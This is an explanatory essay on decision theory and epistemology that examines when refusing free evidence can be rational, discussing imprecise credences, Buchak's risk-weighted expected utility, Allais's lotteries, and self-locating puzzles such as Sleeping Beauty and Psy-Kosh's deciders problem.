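Defenders of precise credences can also explain what is special about Ellsberg's unknown urn. Suppose someone draws ten balls from each urn, putting each ball back before the next draw, and all are red. The subject's credence in red should rise for the unknown urn but stay at 0.5 for the urn known to be half red. So two credences of 0.5 can rest on different amounts of evidence, and this affects how they change when more evidence comes in. This seems to me a serious answer to the objection that precise credences can't represent ignorance, though it doesn't justify the lower prices people put on bets on the unknown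 urn.

Bradley and Steele would give up imprecise credences only as a last resort, because they find the general case for them compelling. They also decline to change how imprecise credences update, although doing so would also prevent dilation. Ye mentions a 2023 proposal in which Das keeps imprecise credences and says that evidence is always valuable only for people who follow a particular decision rule.

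People with precise credences can also prefer to avoid free evidence when there are infinitely many possible answers. Suppose a person tosses a fair coin and then picks a positive whole number. After heads they pick 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. After tails they pick in some way that gives each number probability 0. Anyone who hears the number becomes certain of heads, whatever the number is. Suppose a listener has to choose between an even bet of $1 on tails and a sure loss of 50 cents. Without the number, the bet has an expected value of 0, so they take it. After hearing any number, they would choose the sure loss, so they would rather not hear it.

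The usual response is to ban such probabilities by requiring the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive possibilities to add up to the probability that one of them is true. Pedersen and Wheeler discuss a case with this structure and ask why theorists change the probabilities here but change the decision rule when dilation causes the trouble.

### Accepting that evidence can do harm

Pedersen and Wheeler think the advice to wait for free evidence has reasonable exceptions. They stress that betting before and after learning the answer are different problems. By asking, the bettor exposes their uncertainty about how heads and *p* are connected, and how much that should matter depends on the bettor's beliefs, values and goals.

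Others had already found cases where avoiding evidence looks reasonable. "Is Ignorance Bliss?" (2008), by Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld, examines several, and Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern argued in 2004 that people who represent their uncertainty with a set of probabilities are sometimes better off ignoring information. In the coin case, a bettor who ignores the answer keeps a credence of 0.5 and gets the bet worth 10. But Carnap's rule forbids ignoring evidence one already has, though it does not forbid refusing to hear the answer in the first place.

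One could also say that evidence isn't free if it leaves a person worse off by their own decision rule. The claim that nobody should pay to avoid free evidence would then be true by definition. Bradley and Steele reject this because they find Good's definition of free evidence intuitive and think it applies to many decision theories. By that definition, the answer about the coin is free, since it doesn't change the available acts or their payoffs.

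### Trusting one's better-informed self

Molinari answers White by changing what it means to defer to someone. White's argument requires people to match the range of credences they expect their informed selves to have, whereas Molinari requires them to match only definite judgements about bets. A person finds a bet desirable if every credence function in their committee gives it a positive expected value. Under Molinari's principle of Strong Total Trust, a person defers to their informed self if, on the supposition that the informed self finds a bet desirable, they find it desirable too. A weaker version requires only that, on the same supposition, they do not want to take the other side of the bet.

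He proves that people with imprecise credences always defer to their informed selves in the stronger sense if two conditions hold. First, every member must give some positive credence to every possibility, which in the coin case means that the credences in *p* get arbitrarily close to 0 and 1 without reaching them. Second, the possible answers must form a partition, and the person must conditionalize on the true one. The proof doesn't depend on how people should make a series of decisions, which the other replies disagree about.

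For a choice between two acts, the principle amounts to trusting a sealed box that contains whichever act the informed self definitely prefers, or a default act if there is no definite preference. People who satisfy Strong Total Trust prefer the box to the default whenever there is some chance that the two differ. If the credence in *p* spans 0.7 to 0.9 and the default is to bet, the box contains the bet after "same" and declining after "different". Every member values the box at between 15 and 25 and the default bet at 10, so every member prefers the box.

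When the credence in *p* spans nearly everything from 0 to 1, the informed bettor has no definite preference after either answer. The box then always contains the default, so the bettor can satisfy the principle and still have no reason to learn the answer. Molinari accepts that valuing evidence in his sense is compatible with being allowed to pay to avoid it, and that supporters of gamma-maximin may reject his definition of a desirable bet. His results about the sealed box cover only choices between two acts, and he leaves open whether they extend to choices among more.

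## Agents who give extra weight to bad outcomes

Ellsberg's subjects disliked bets whose probabilities they didn't know. Many people depart from expected utility even when they know every probability, because they give extra weight to an act's bad outcomes. Someone like this can have precise credences, update correctly and still have reason to refuse free evidence.

### Allais's lotteries

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, use a version with smaller prizes. A person holds one of 100 equally likely tickets and chooses separately between L1 and L2 and between L3 and L4.

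| Ticket held | L1 pays | L2 pays | L3 pays | L4 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 2–11 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 12–100 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 because L1 is safe, but prefer L4 to L3 because neither of those is safe and L4 has the bigger prize. No utilities for money can produce this pair of preferences. L1 and L2 pay the same as each other on tickets 12–100, and so do L3 and L4, so only tickets 1–11 matter to either choice. On those tickets, L1 pays the same as L3, and L2 pays the same as L4. Expected utility theory therefore requires anyone who prefers L1 to L2 to prefer L3 to L4.

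### Buchak's theory

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that Allais's preferences can be rational. In her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, a person has credences, utilities and also a risk function *r*, which turns probabilities into weights. If u₁ is the utility of an act's worst possible result, u₂ that of the next worst, and so on,

REU = u₁ + r(P(u₂ or better)) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P(u₃ or better)) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

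The formula starts from the worst result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of getting at least that much. The function *r* rises from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Buchak's usual example of a risk-avoidant function is *r*(*p*) = *p*², which gives an improvement with probability 0.5 a weight of only 0.25.

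The philosopher Rachael Briggs calls a person with this function Rhoda and an expected-utility maximiser Eulalie. Suppose a fair coin toss will win or lose them 1 unit of utility. Eulalie values the toss at 0, while Rhoda values it at −1 + 0.25 × 2 = −0.5. In a review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed calculates that adding 2 to the winning side would persuade Rhoda to accept, but so would adding 0.67 to the losing side. Rhoda's caution is different from valuing each additional dollar less than the one before, since the utilities already allow for that.

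Rhoda has Allais's preferences. Counting a dollar as one unit, she values L1 at 1,000 and L2 at 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 = 990.1. She values L3 at 0.11² × 1,000 = 12.1 and L4 at 0.1² × 2,000 = 20.

Suppose she must choose between L1 and L2 and can first find out whether her ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, L1 is still worth 1,000 to her, but L2 is now worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, so she will switch to L2. If it isn't, her choice makes no difference. So finding out first is equivalent to taking L2, and she would pay up to $9.90 not to find out.

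Any theory that permits Allais's preferences has this consequence for people who choose afresh at each point. Once they know that the ticket is one of the first eleven, the two choices are the same, so their preference must change in one of them. Campbell-Moore and Salow cite a more general result by Peter Wakker, who showed in 1988 that no theory allowing *any* violation of the sure-thing principle can require such people always to look at free evidence.

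### A test that Rhoda refuses

A simpler case shows why this happens. Rhoda has credence 0.9 in a hypothesis H. A bold act yields 10 if H is true and 0 otherwise, and a safe act yields 7 either way. If she acts now, the bold act is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 to her, so she takes it. She could instead run a free test first, which is right 70% of the time whether or not H is true.

If the test is positive, which has probability 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66, her credence in H rises to about 0.95 and she takes the bold act. If it is negative, which has probability 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34, her credence falls to 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79. The bold act is then worth 0.79² × 10, or about 6.3, so she takes the safe act.

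To value testing first, she lists the final results. She gets 0 with probability 0.03 (a positive report when H is false), 7 with probability 0.34 and 10 with probability 0.63. Her chance of getting at least 7 is 0.97, so testing first is worth

0.97² × 7 + 0.63² × 3 = 6.59 + 1.19 = 7.78.

This is less than 8.1, so she declines the test. Eulalie would take the bold act after either report, since its expected utility is still 7.9 after a negative one. The test therefore neither helps nor harms her.

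Eulalie takes the bold act whenever her credence in H is above 0.7, but Rhoda takes it only when the square of her credence is above 0.7, which means a credence above about 0.84. A negative report leaves Rhoda's credence between these two thresholds, so she gives up the bold act. This saves her from getting 0 with probability 0.07, but leaves her with 3 less with probability 0.27, because most negative reports are false alarms. By her present standards, running the test adds a chance that she will give up a good bet.

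In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak attributes these agents' refusal of free evidence to the risk that the evidence will be misleading, which can outweigh the gains from evidence that isn't. The risk depends on how accurate the test is.

| Accuracy of the test | Credence in H after a negative report | Rhoda's act after it | Value to Rhoda of testing first | Value to Eulalie of testing first |
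|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.86 | Bold | 8.10 | 9.00 |
| 70% | 0.79 | Safe | 7.78 | 9.00 |
| 80% | 0.69 | Safe | 8.28 | 9.02 |
| 90% | 0.50 | Safe | 8.83 | 9.36 |

Acting now is worth 8.1 to Rhoda and 9 to Eulalie. A test below about 64% accuracy does Rhoda no harm, because it can't change her choice, and she wants any test above about 77%. She avoids only the tests in between, which are informative enough to change her choice but not conclusive enough to be worth the risk. Risk weighting can even make evidence more valuable. Rhoda would give up a little for a 78% test, which is worth nothing to Eulalie.

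Rhoda has to calculate from the final results. If she took the value of her best act after each report and averaged those values, as in Good's formula, she would get 0.66 × 9.11 + 0.34 × 7 = 8.39 and run the test. But her present value for an act isn't the average of its later values, so the first step of Good's proof fails. For the bold act, the present value is 8.1 and the average is 8.16. Unlike Eulalie, Rhoda can't replace a later choice with its value and carry on calculating, which Briggs counts as a practical drawback of the theory.

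### Faith as a decision to stop looking

*Can it be Rational to have Faith?* (Buchak 2011) uses this result to defend faith. It argues that faith in a claim requires a person to stop searching for evidence and act on the claim, but doesn't require more confidence than the evidence supports. Under expected utility theory, this can be rational when more evidence would be expensive or slow to arrive. Under a more permissive theory like Buchak's, it can be rational even when the evidence is free.

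In *Is it Rational to Have Faith?*, a 2019 MIT OpenCourseWare handout, Anna is deciding whether to marry Bates before the verdict in his trial. Marrying him is worth 10 to her if he is innocent and 0 if he is guilty, and refusing is worth 1. She expects an innocent verdict with probability 0.9, after which she would be 99% sure he is innocent. After a guilty verdict she would be 12% sure. With r(p) = p², marrying him after a guilty verdict would be worth only 0.12² × 10 = 0.144, so she would refuse. An expected-utility maximiser would still marry him, because the expected utility would be 1.2.

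The handout gives accepting now a value of 9.03 and waiting 8.11, but the 9.03 leaves out the risk function. Anna's present credence in his innocence is 0.903, so accepting now is worth 0.903² × 10 = 8.15. Waiting is worth 8.13 if intermediate results aren't rounded. She should still accept now, but even a slight practical advantage to waiting would make that the better choice.

The handout's definition of faith also requires Anna to go through with the marriage if she receives evidence against Bates. The calculation gives her a reason not to hear the verdict, but under the same theory she should refuse him if she hears a guilty verdict anyway. To keep faith then, she would need to be resolute, sticking to her earlier plan despite her new preference.

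### Does accuracy require looking?

Someone who accepts Buchak's theory could still think there is something wrong with avoiding evidence. Perhaps Rhoda acts sensibly as a gambler but badly as an inquirer. Buchak suggested this distinction, but Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that it doesn't support the criticism. They assume that gathering evidence is good inquiry when it promotes accurate credences, and that a risk-avoidant inquirer should judge this by *risk-weighted* expected accuracy.

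A credence is more accurate the closer it is to the truth, which counts as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is minus the square of the distance between the credence and the truth. If Rhoda's credence in a claim is 0.8, she maximises her risk-weighted Brier score by moving to 0.64 without any new evidence, and from there by moving to 0.5. Campbell-Moore and Salow think that rational people should not regard any other credence as a better guide to the truth than their own, so Rhoda needs a different measure. For r(p) = p², one that works is the Brier score divided by the credence or 1 minus the credence, whichever is larger.

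Rhoda and Eulalie each have credence 0.65 in a claim X and can learn for free whether E is true. Their credence in X will rise to 0.7 if E is true and fall to 0.6 if it is false. On the adjusted measure, Rhoda's risk-weighted expected accuracy is −0.455 if she doesn't look and −0.470 if she does, so as an inquirer she does better not to look. Eulalie's expected accuracy, on the ordinary Brier score, is −0.2275 if she doesn't look and −0.225 if she does, so she should look.

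Campbell-Moore and Salow prove that for every smooth risk-avoidant function there is a case like this, whichever suitable measure of accuracy the person uses. As before, the reason is that evidence can move a credence away from the truth, and a risk-avoidant person gives this possibility extra weight. But here the evidence doesn't have to be strong enough to change a choice, because any relevant evidence changes the person's accuracy.

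The result assumes that attitudes to risk should affect how people pursue truth. Campbell-Moore and Salow defend this assumption by pointing out that, on Buchak's account, the risk function describes how a person pursues goals and isn't itself a goal, so it should apply to epistemic goals too. If inquirers should instead be neutral about risk, a person who cared only about accuracy could be required to do one thing as an inquirer and another as a chooser, despite having the same goal in both roles.

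### Should Rhoda conditionalize?

If looking can be bad for accuracy, perhaps Rhoda is responding wrongly to what she learns. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2020), in *Accurate Updating for the Risk-Sensitive*, examine two ways of using accuracy to choose an updating rule.

The first question is which credence is best in the possibilities that remain once E is known. They argue that a risk-sensitive person should answer it by conditionalizing, as a risk-neutral person does. The second question, considered before the evidence arrives, is which complete plan for responding to E and to not-E is best. For Eulalie the best plan is again to conditionalize, but for Rhoda it usually isn't. Suppose Rhoda's credence in X is 0.75, E and not-E are equally likely, and conditionalizing would move her to 0.7 or 0.8. The best plan by her present standards is to stay at 0.75 whatever she learns.

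Campbell-Moore and Salow think she should conditionalize anyway, and they argue for this using Allais's lotteries. Before Rhoda learns anything, her best plan is to take L1 over L2, and L4 over L3, even if she learns that her ticket is one of the first eleven. Once she learns it, the two choices are identical, and she prefers the risky lottery in both. They believe she should then follow her current preferences, so she isn't bound by plans that looked best earlier, including plans about what to believe. They conclude that if accuracy gives risk-sensitive people a reason to update in any particular way, it is a reason to conditionalize. The argument depends on rejecting resolute choice, which they find implausible but don't examine in detail.

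### Is the theory wrong, or the duty to look?

Campbell-Moore and Salow leave open whether to give up risk avoidance or the duty to look. Briggs would give up risk avoidance. Suppose Rhoda is about to choose between L1 and L2, and someone offers her $5 to find out first whether her ticket is one of the first eleven. If she accepts, she will end up with L2 plus $5, which is worth 995.1 to her, so she refuses and takes L1, a certain $1,000. But she could have accepted the $5, learned the answer and still chosen L1, for a certain $1,005.

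Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, replies that this better sequence was never available to Rhoda at any one time. Before learning, she can't choose on behalf of her later self, and after learning, her later self doesn't want L1. Buchak compares her to two people playing a game who each do their best given what the other will do, but end up with a result they both like less than another possible one. This is unfortunate, but neither player is irrational. Someone who thinks a person is more unified than two players can recommend resolute choice, and a resolute Rhoda would accept the $5 and take L1. Buchak thinks this may be the better option on that view of persons, though she doesn't settle which view is right.

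Ahmed doesn't accept the reply about availability. He thinks an act is available to a person who would do it if they wanted to, and Rhoda would choose L1 after learning if she wanted to. Knowing in advance that she won't want to doesn't remove the option. He compares her to a drinker who would like to have one glass of wine, knows that one will lead to two, and so has none. The drinker's plan is sensible, but the drinker still loses something because of the weakness.

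Ahmed also objects that Rhoda declines the test even though she can foresee how she would respond to either result. If the test for H is positive, she will take the bold act, as she would have without the test, and if it is negative, she will be glad she ran it. As Ahmed reports, Buchak answers that each preference is right for the time at which Rhoda has it, because "there is no fact of the matter about which perspective is better". That answer makes Rhoda consistent, but her later self has all of her earlier evidence and more, so someone who wants to use their evidence well still has reason to prefer the later perspective.

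The dispute is over whether rationality requires the sure-thing principle. Buchak accepts the weaker principle that if one act is at least as good as another in every individual state, it is at least as good overall. She denies that the same holds when we group states into larger events and compare the acts as gambles within each event. Ahmed thinks the reasons for the weaker principle also support the stronger one. Suppose someone prefers lottery ticket X to lottery ticket Y, and a coin toss will give them one of these tickets on heads and a fixed prize on tails. It seems obvious that they should want X to be the ticket they get on heads, but Buchak's theory lets them prefer Y. Her defenders can answer that the fixed prize affects how risky the whole gamble is, which is why L1 is attractive.

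Pettigrew raises a different objection, which wouldn't restore the duty to look. In *Buchak on risk and rationality II*, a blog post, he accepts the constraints that Buchak places on preferences but objects to how she derives them from credences and utilities. He argues that people should prefer the act whose utility they estimate to be higher, and that the best estimates are expected utilities. Buchak illustrates the argument with a fair coin, a bet on heads and a bet on tails that each pay 100 or nothing, and a sure 50. Eulalie values all three at 50, while Rhoda values each bet at 25. However the coin lands, the squared errors total 5,000 for Eulalie's estimates and 6,250 for Rhoda's. Buchak replies that the value of an act isn't a forecast of its result, and that Rhoda doesn't regard all errors as equally bad. She admits that she therefore can't describe Rhoda as trying to estimate accurately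 what her acts are worth.

In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, Pettigrew argues that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can, by describing outcomes so that their utility depends partly on the gamble they came from. Buchak objects that the resulting utilities don't correspond to any recognisable attitude. Even if the redescription works, Rhoda prefers not to run the test. Running it changes the gamble she faces and so changes the utilities of the outcomes, which violates one of the conditions of Good's theorem.

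For people who choose afresh at each point, Wakker's result makes refusing evidence a consequence of any violation of the sure-thing principle, so critics cannot count it as a separate defect in Allais's preferences. The $5 offer does show that the violation can cost money, and I. J. Good's theorem explains why Eulalie never has to pay that cost. For someone who still finds Allais's preferences reasonable after seeing the cost, the duty to look holds only under expected utility theory, or for people who can keep to a plan.

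## Evidence about who or when you are

By Good's theorem, expected-utility maximisers never expect to do worse by taking free evidence about the world. The theorem does not cover evidence about who they are or what time it is. Philosophers call beliefs on these matters self-locating, and a person may need them to act at all. Briggs's *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (2009) retells John Perry's story of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a Stanford library who finds a biography of himself. Even if the book gives the aisle and floor where Lingens is standing that day, it won't help him find the exit until he learns that he is Lingens.

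### Why the proof leaves it out

The states in Good's proof are ways the whole world might be, and which one is true doesn't change over time, but "It is Monday" is true one day and false the next. Darren Bradley (2007), in *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry*, describes somebody who is certain that it is January and will soon believe that it is February. Conditionalization can't produce that change, because it never raises a credence from 0.

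This problem alone is easy to fix. *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality* (Schwarz 2025) describes a rule called shifted conditionalization. The new credence in a claim is the old credence that the claim *would be* true after the update, given that the evidence would be true then. Someone who goes to bed on Sunday expecting to sleep one night therefore wakes up certain that it is Monday. Schwarz shows that this rule gives the highest expected accuracy if the possible evidence forms a partition and each situation leads to exactly one later situation. Both conditions hold when someone glances at a watch.

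The conditions of Good's theorem fail when someone wakes twice in the same world without remembering the first waking. If somebody tells her the day each time, she hears "Monday" once and "Tuesday" once in that world, so the two answers don't partition the worlds. Good's formula assigns each world one answer and one choice, but she hears two answers and chooses twice.

### Sleeping Beauty

The standard example is Adam Elga's Sleeping Beauty problem, published in 2000. On Sunday, researchers tell Beauty that they will put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they will wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. The problem is what her credence in heads should be when she wakes and can't tell which day it is.

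Elga's answer is 1/3, and philosophers who agree with him are known as thirders. Beauty has three possibilities to consider: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, and tails and Tuesday. If the coin landed tails, nothing she can see favours either day, so she should give the two tails possibilities equal credence. If she learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, since the researchers could toss the coin on Monday night without changing the experiment, and a fair coin not yet tossed has an even chance of landing heads. So she should also give the two Monday possibilities equal credence, which makes all three equal.

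David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2, the position of the halfers. He argued that Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday, and that waking up tells her nothing new about the coin because she knew all along that she would wake up. He gave heads-and-Monday a credence of 1/2 and each of the two tails possibilities 1/4. On his view, if she then learns that it is Monday, she should conditionalize, which raises her credence in heads to (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3. Other halfers, including Nick Bostrom and Christopher Meacham, think it should stay at 1/2.

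Bradley, a halfer, defends a general principle behind Lewis's reply, that learning a self-locating truth one fully expected to learn should never change one's credence about what the world is like. For example, a person on a rollercoaster who can see the loop ahead, and is certain of reaching it, learns on arrival that "I am at the loop now". On this principle, learning that should not change the person's credence about what the world is like.

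Thirders can answer that Beauty does learn something relevant. Russell (2020), in *Sleeping Beauty's Evidence*, imagines a person who wakes disoriented and finds three trustworthy cards. The person learns from them that it is Monday or Tuesday, that someone has tossed a fair coin, and that the person doesn't wake on Tuesday if the coin landed heads. After the first two cards, the four combinations of day and result each have probability 1/4. The third card rules out heads and Tuesday, which leaves each of the other three with probability 1/3. Beauty has all of this evidence when she wakes, though she got it differently.

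Beauty's credence in heads must then fall from 1/2 to 1/3 whatever happens, and she can foresee this on Sunday. Russell accepts this and compares it to asking a friend to wake him tonight only if he is popular. If he wakes up, he has good news, and if he is unpopular, he sleeps through the night and learns nothing, so he can get evidence for his popularity but never against it. In the same way, Beauty is asleep on the one occasion that would have given her evidence for heads. This reply makes 1/3 reasonable, but it gives up the step in Good's proof that makes the present credence an average of the later ones.

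### Fixing a rule on Sunday or deciding on waking

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, someone will offer her a bet on heads that costs 40 and pays 100. On Sunday she can calculate that always accepting would gain 60 after heads, when she wakes once, and lose 80 after tails, when she wakes twice. The average is (60 − 80) / 2 = −10, so always declining is better.

If she leaves the decision until she wakes, the result depends on her credence and on which bets she counts. A halfer who counts only the current bet calculates its expected value as 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10. She accepts each time she wakes and loses 10 on average, because tails costs her 40 twice, which her calculation left out.

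A thirder can make the opposite mistake. Suppose the bet is on tails, costs 70 and pays 100. She may reason that nothing distinguishes her two wakings, so she will choose the same way at both, and accepting now means gaining 60 in total if the coin landed tails. She then values accepting at (1/3) × (−70) + (2/3) × 60, or about 16.7. But by her Sunday credence of 1/2 in tails, always accepting is worth (−70 + 60) / 2 = −5. She has counted the extra waking twice, once in her credence and again in the payoff.

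| | Accept the heads bet at 40 | Accept the tails bet at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Value on Sunday | −10 | −5 |
| Halfer, counting the present bet only | 10 | −20 |
| Halfer, counting both bets | −10 | −5 |
| Thirder, counting the present bet only | −6.7 | −3.3 |
| Thirder, counting both bets | −33.3 | 16.7 |

A halfer who counts both bets calculates the same expected values as on Sunday. A thirder who counts only the present bet calculates two-thirds of those values, so she accepts and declines the same bets as the Sunday rule. A halfer who counts only the present bet, or a thirder who counts both, can lose money that Beauty would have kept by fixing her choice in advance. Good's theorem rules out this kind of loss in ordinary cases.

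Briggs connects these pairings to decision theories. Beauty's choice at one waking doesn't cause her choice at the other, so under causal decision theory she should count only the present bet. But her present choice is excellent evidence about the other one, so under evidential decision theory she should count both. Briggs concludes that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers.

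The argument uses Dutch books, which are sets of bets that a person will accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock devised one against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that loses 15 on heads and wins 15 on tails. At each waking she accepts one that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. (A tiny bonus on each bet makes it worth taking.) After heads she has lost 15 and won 10, and after tails she has won 15 and lost 20 over two wakings, so she loses about 5 either way. Briggs points out that this Dutch book works only against a causal halfer, because an evidential halfer would refuse the bet on waking. Briggs then constructs a similar one against evidential thirders. The Sunday bet wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails, and each waking bet loses 20 on heads and wins 5 on tails, so she again loses about 5 either way.

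These Dutch books are fair because Beauty knows all the terms. A bookie who offered the later bet only on Monday would reveal the day, and a thirder who knew the scheme would change her credence on hearing the offer. Briggs proves that causal thirders and evidential halfers are safe from every fair Dutch book, assuming that Beauty bets the same way at wakings she can't tell apart, that her betting is no evidence about the coin, and that each bet pays out separately.

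Schwarz gives a case in which the wakings don't have separate payouts. On Sunday, a thirder accepts a bet that wins 8 on heads and loses 7 on tails. At each waking she may say "deal". If the coin landed heads, she loses 9 by saying it. If it landed tails, she gains a total of 6 by saying it at both wakings. Let *q* be her credence that she says "deal" at the other waking, given tails. Under causal decision theory, saying it is then worth −3 + 4*q* to her. If *q* is above 3/4, she says it and ends up 1 worse off whichever way the coin landed. A halfer who treats her two choices as one would value "deal" at (−9 + 6) / 2 = −1.5 and refuse. The thirder's protection against such a loss therefore depends on payoffs adding up over the wakings, while the halfer's calculation matches Sunday's whether or not they do.

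Now suppose someone will tell Beauty the day at each waking, and she can then buy a bet that pays 100 on heads. If the bet costs 40, a thirder will accept on Monday, when her credence in heads is 1/2, and decline on Tuesday. By her Sunday credences, the information is worth (60 − 40) / 2 = 10, since she would decline the bet without it. For a halfer who follows Lewis, the information can be harmful. If the bet costs 60, she would decline it without knowing the day. On learning that it is Monday, she raises her credence in heads to 2/3 and accepts, for an expected loss of 10 by her Sunday credences, since (40 − 60) / 2 = −10. By her credences on waking, however, learning the day is worth 5, so she wants to know it. Good's theorem holds for the current bet when she evaluates it over the three possibilities open to her on waking, but it doesn't hold between Sunday and the waking.

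### The deciders

A similar reversal can happen without drugs or lost days, when people learn an ordinary fact about themselves. Psy-Kosh, a commenter on the rationality forum LessWrong, devised the case, and the post *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* gives a simple version. Ten people who want to help a charity go into separate rooms, and a donor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, one of them, picked at random, becomes a "decider", and if it lands tails, nine of them do. The donor tells each person only their own status, then asks each decider to say "yea" or "nay".

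| | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| All deciders say yea | $100 | $1,000 |
| All deciders say nay | $700 | $700 |
| The deciders disagree | (impossible) | $0 |

If the ten can agree on a plan beforehand, saying yea is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1,000 = $550 and saying nay is worth $700, so they agree on nay. Then one of them learns that she is a decider. This was nine times as likely after tails as after heads, so her credence in tails rises to 0.9. Saying yea now seems to be worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910. Every other decider can reason the same way, so they all say yea, and on average the charity gets $550 instead of $700.

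Psy-Kosh's original comment, *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, has different numbers. Twenty people each draw a marble from a bucket that is equally likely to hold 18 green and 2 red or 18 red and 2 green. The payoffs come from an earlier puzzle by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky about copies of one person who wake up in green or red rooms. If everyone with green agrees, each of them gains $1 and each person with red loses $3. The group gains $12 if the bucket is mostly green and loses $52 if it is mostly red, so agreeing is worth −$20 on average before the draw. Someone who draws green becomes 90% sure that the bucket is mostly green, and agreeing then seems to be worth 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = $5.60. Psy-Kosh's point was that the puzzle doesn't need copies of one person, since twenty strangers with marbles face the same difficulty.

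Good's formula for choosing later gives too high a figure here. Each of the ten has a 0.5 chance of being a decider, so the formula gives an expected payoff of 0.5 × 910 + 0.5 × 700 = $805 for choosing after learning one's status. That would be right for someone who could answer yea for the group when she is a decider and nay when she isn't. One reply to the restated problem imagines an outsider who can do something very similar. She opens one of the ten doors at random, sees whether the person inside is a decider, and then answers for everyone. She averages $805, so looking is worth $105 to her. But in the original problem only deciders have a say, so a plan to answer "yea if I'm a decider" produces yea however the coin lands.

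### The credence, the decision rule or the plan

Some readers of the deciders case argue that the credence in tails should stay at 1/2. The deciders as a group were always going to learn that they are deciders, they say, so the group learns nothing. This reasoning works for valuing the group's plan, but it is hard to believe as an account of what any one decider should think. However the coin lands, nine of the ten people will infer the result correctly from their own status. A decider would be foolish to refuse a private bet of 70 to win 100 on tails. Yudkowsky, replying to Psy-Kosh, agreed that anyone who draws a green marble should be 90% sure of the mostly green bucket.

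The post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends pairing evidential decision theory with thirder-style credences, and objects more generally to using bets to settle credences. It argues that thirder-style credences have their own justification, and that a poor fit with a decision theory is no reason to think them mistaken. If that is right, we can't use the losses in the table to decide whether Beauty's credence should be 1/2 or 1/3.

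The decision rule is a more promising place to look. The figure of $910 rests on the assumption that when one decider says yea, all of them do. If the others have settled on nay, a decider who says yea brings in $100 after heads and nothing after tails, so yea is worth an expected $10 and nay is worth $700. If the others have settled on yea, yea is worth $910 and nay only $70. So a decider with credence 0.9 who takes the others' choices as given has no reason to abandon the agreed plan. She abandons it only if she combines a credence based on her own status with a choice made for everyone, which repeats the evidential thirder's double counting. She can also correct for the double counting by counting only her share of the donation, which is a ninth after tails and all of it after heads. Yea is then worth 0.9 × 1,000 / 9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110, and nay is worth 0.9 × 700 / 9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140.

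Psy-Kosh kept the updated credence and let the plan govern the choice. On this view, the payout rules can make it right to act as though one hadn't updated, without changing what one should believe. Updateless decision theory, which writers on LessWrong developed, generalizes this into a rule to carry out whichever policy was best before the evidence came in. According to the post that restates the problem, this is a full solution only if it also identifies the error in the $910 calculation. Savage's way of thinking about plans helps to identify the error, because the plan worth $805 was never available to the group. If the deciders still think of their answers as a joint choice once they are in their rooms, they must be resolute to follow the plan.

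### Is memory loss to blame?

Schwarz attributes Beauty's trouble to the drug, not to self-locating belief as such. An ideal Beauty would forget nothing, would know what day it is whenever she woke, and couldn't fall for any of the Dutch books. The researchers make this impossible if the coin lands tails, so he asks what Beauty can best do in that situation. He judges this by the expected accuracy, as assessed on Sunday, of her credence on waking.

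After tails, Beauty has the same credence at both wakings, and she can either average or add their scores. If she averages them, the heads waking gets weight 1/2 and each tails waking 1/4, so the most accurate credence in heads is 1/2. If she adds them, all three wakings get equal weight, and the most accurate credence is 1/3. Briggs had already made this calculation and matched adding with causal decision theory and averaging with evidential decision theory.

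Schwarz argues for averaging on other grounds. He imagines that a machine will scan and destroy Fred's body while he sleeps, then rebuild it on a moon. If a coin lands tails, the machine will also rebuild him on a second moon. With adding, Fred should wake up with credence 2/3 in tails. More generally, adding implies that people should grow steadily more confident in any theory on which they keep splitting into copies, such as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, without getting evidence for it. That seems wrong, though it will trouble only someone who thinks that earlier credences should constrain later ones.

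So good updating leaves Beauty's credence in heads at 1/2. But Schwarz also accepts the arguments, like Russell's, that her evidence on waking supports heads only to degree 1/3. He thinks both answers are right, because they answer different questions. What a person ought to believe depends on their earlier credences as well as their present evidence, so when memory fails, it can differ from what their present evidence supports.

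Schwarz applies this to a variant that thirders use. The researchers wake Beauty on both days and wipe her memory of Monday however the coin lands, and after heads they give her a signal soon after she wakes on Tuesday. If she gets no signal, her evidence about the coin is the same as in the original story, and updating here also leads to a credence of 1/3 in heads. Unlike in the original story, though, she knew on Sunday that her credence would occur twice however the coin landed. Schwarz concedes that halfers who follow causal decision theory can be exploited, but he isn't surprised that someone can be exploited after the researchers have forced her away from the ideal.

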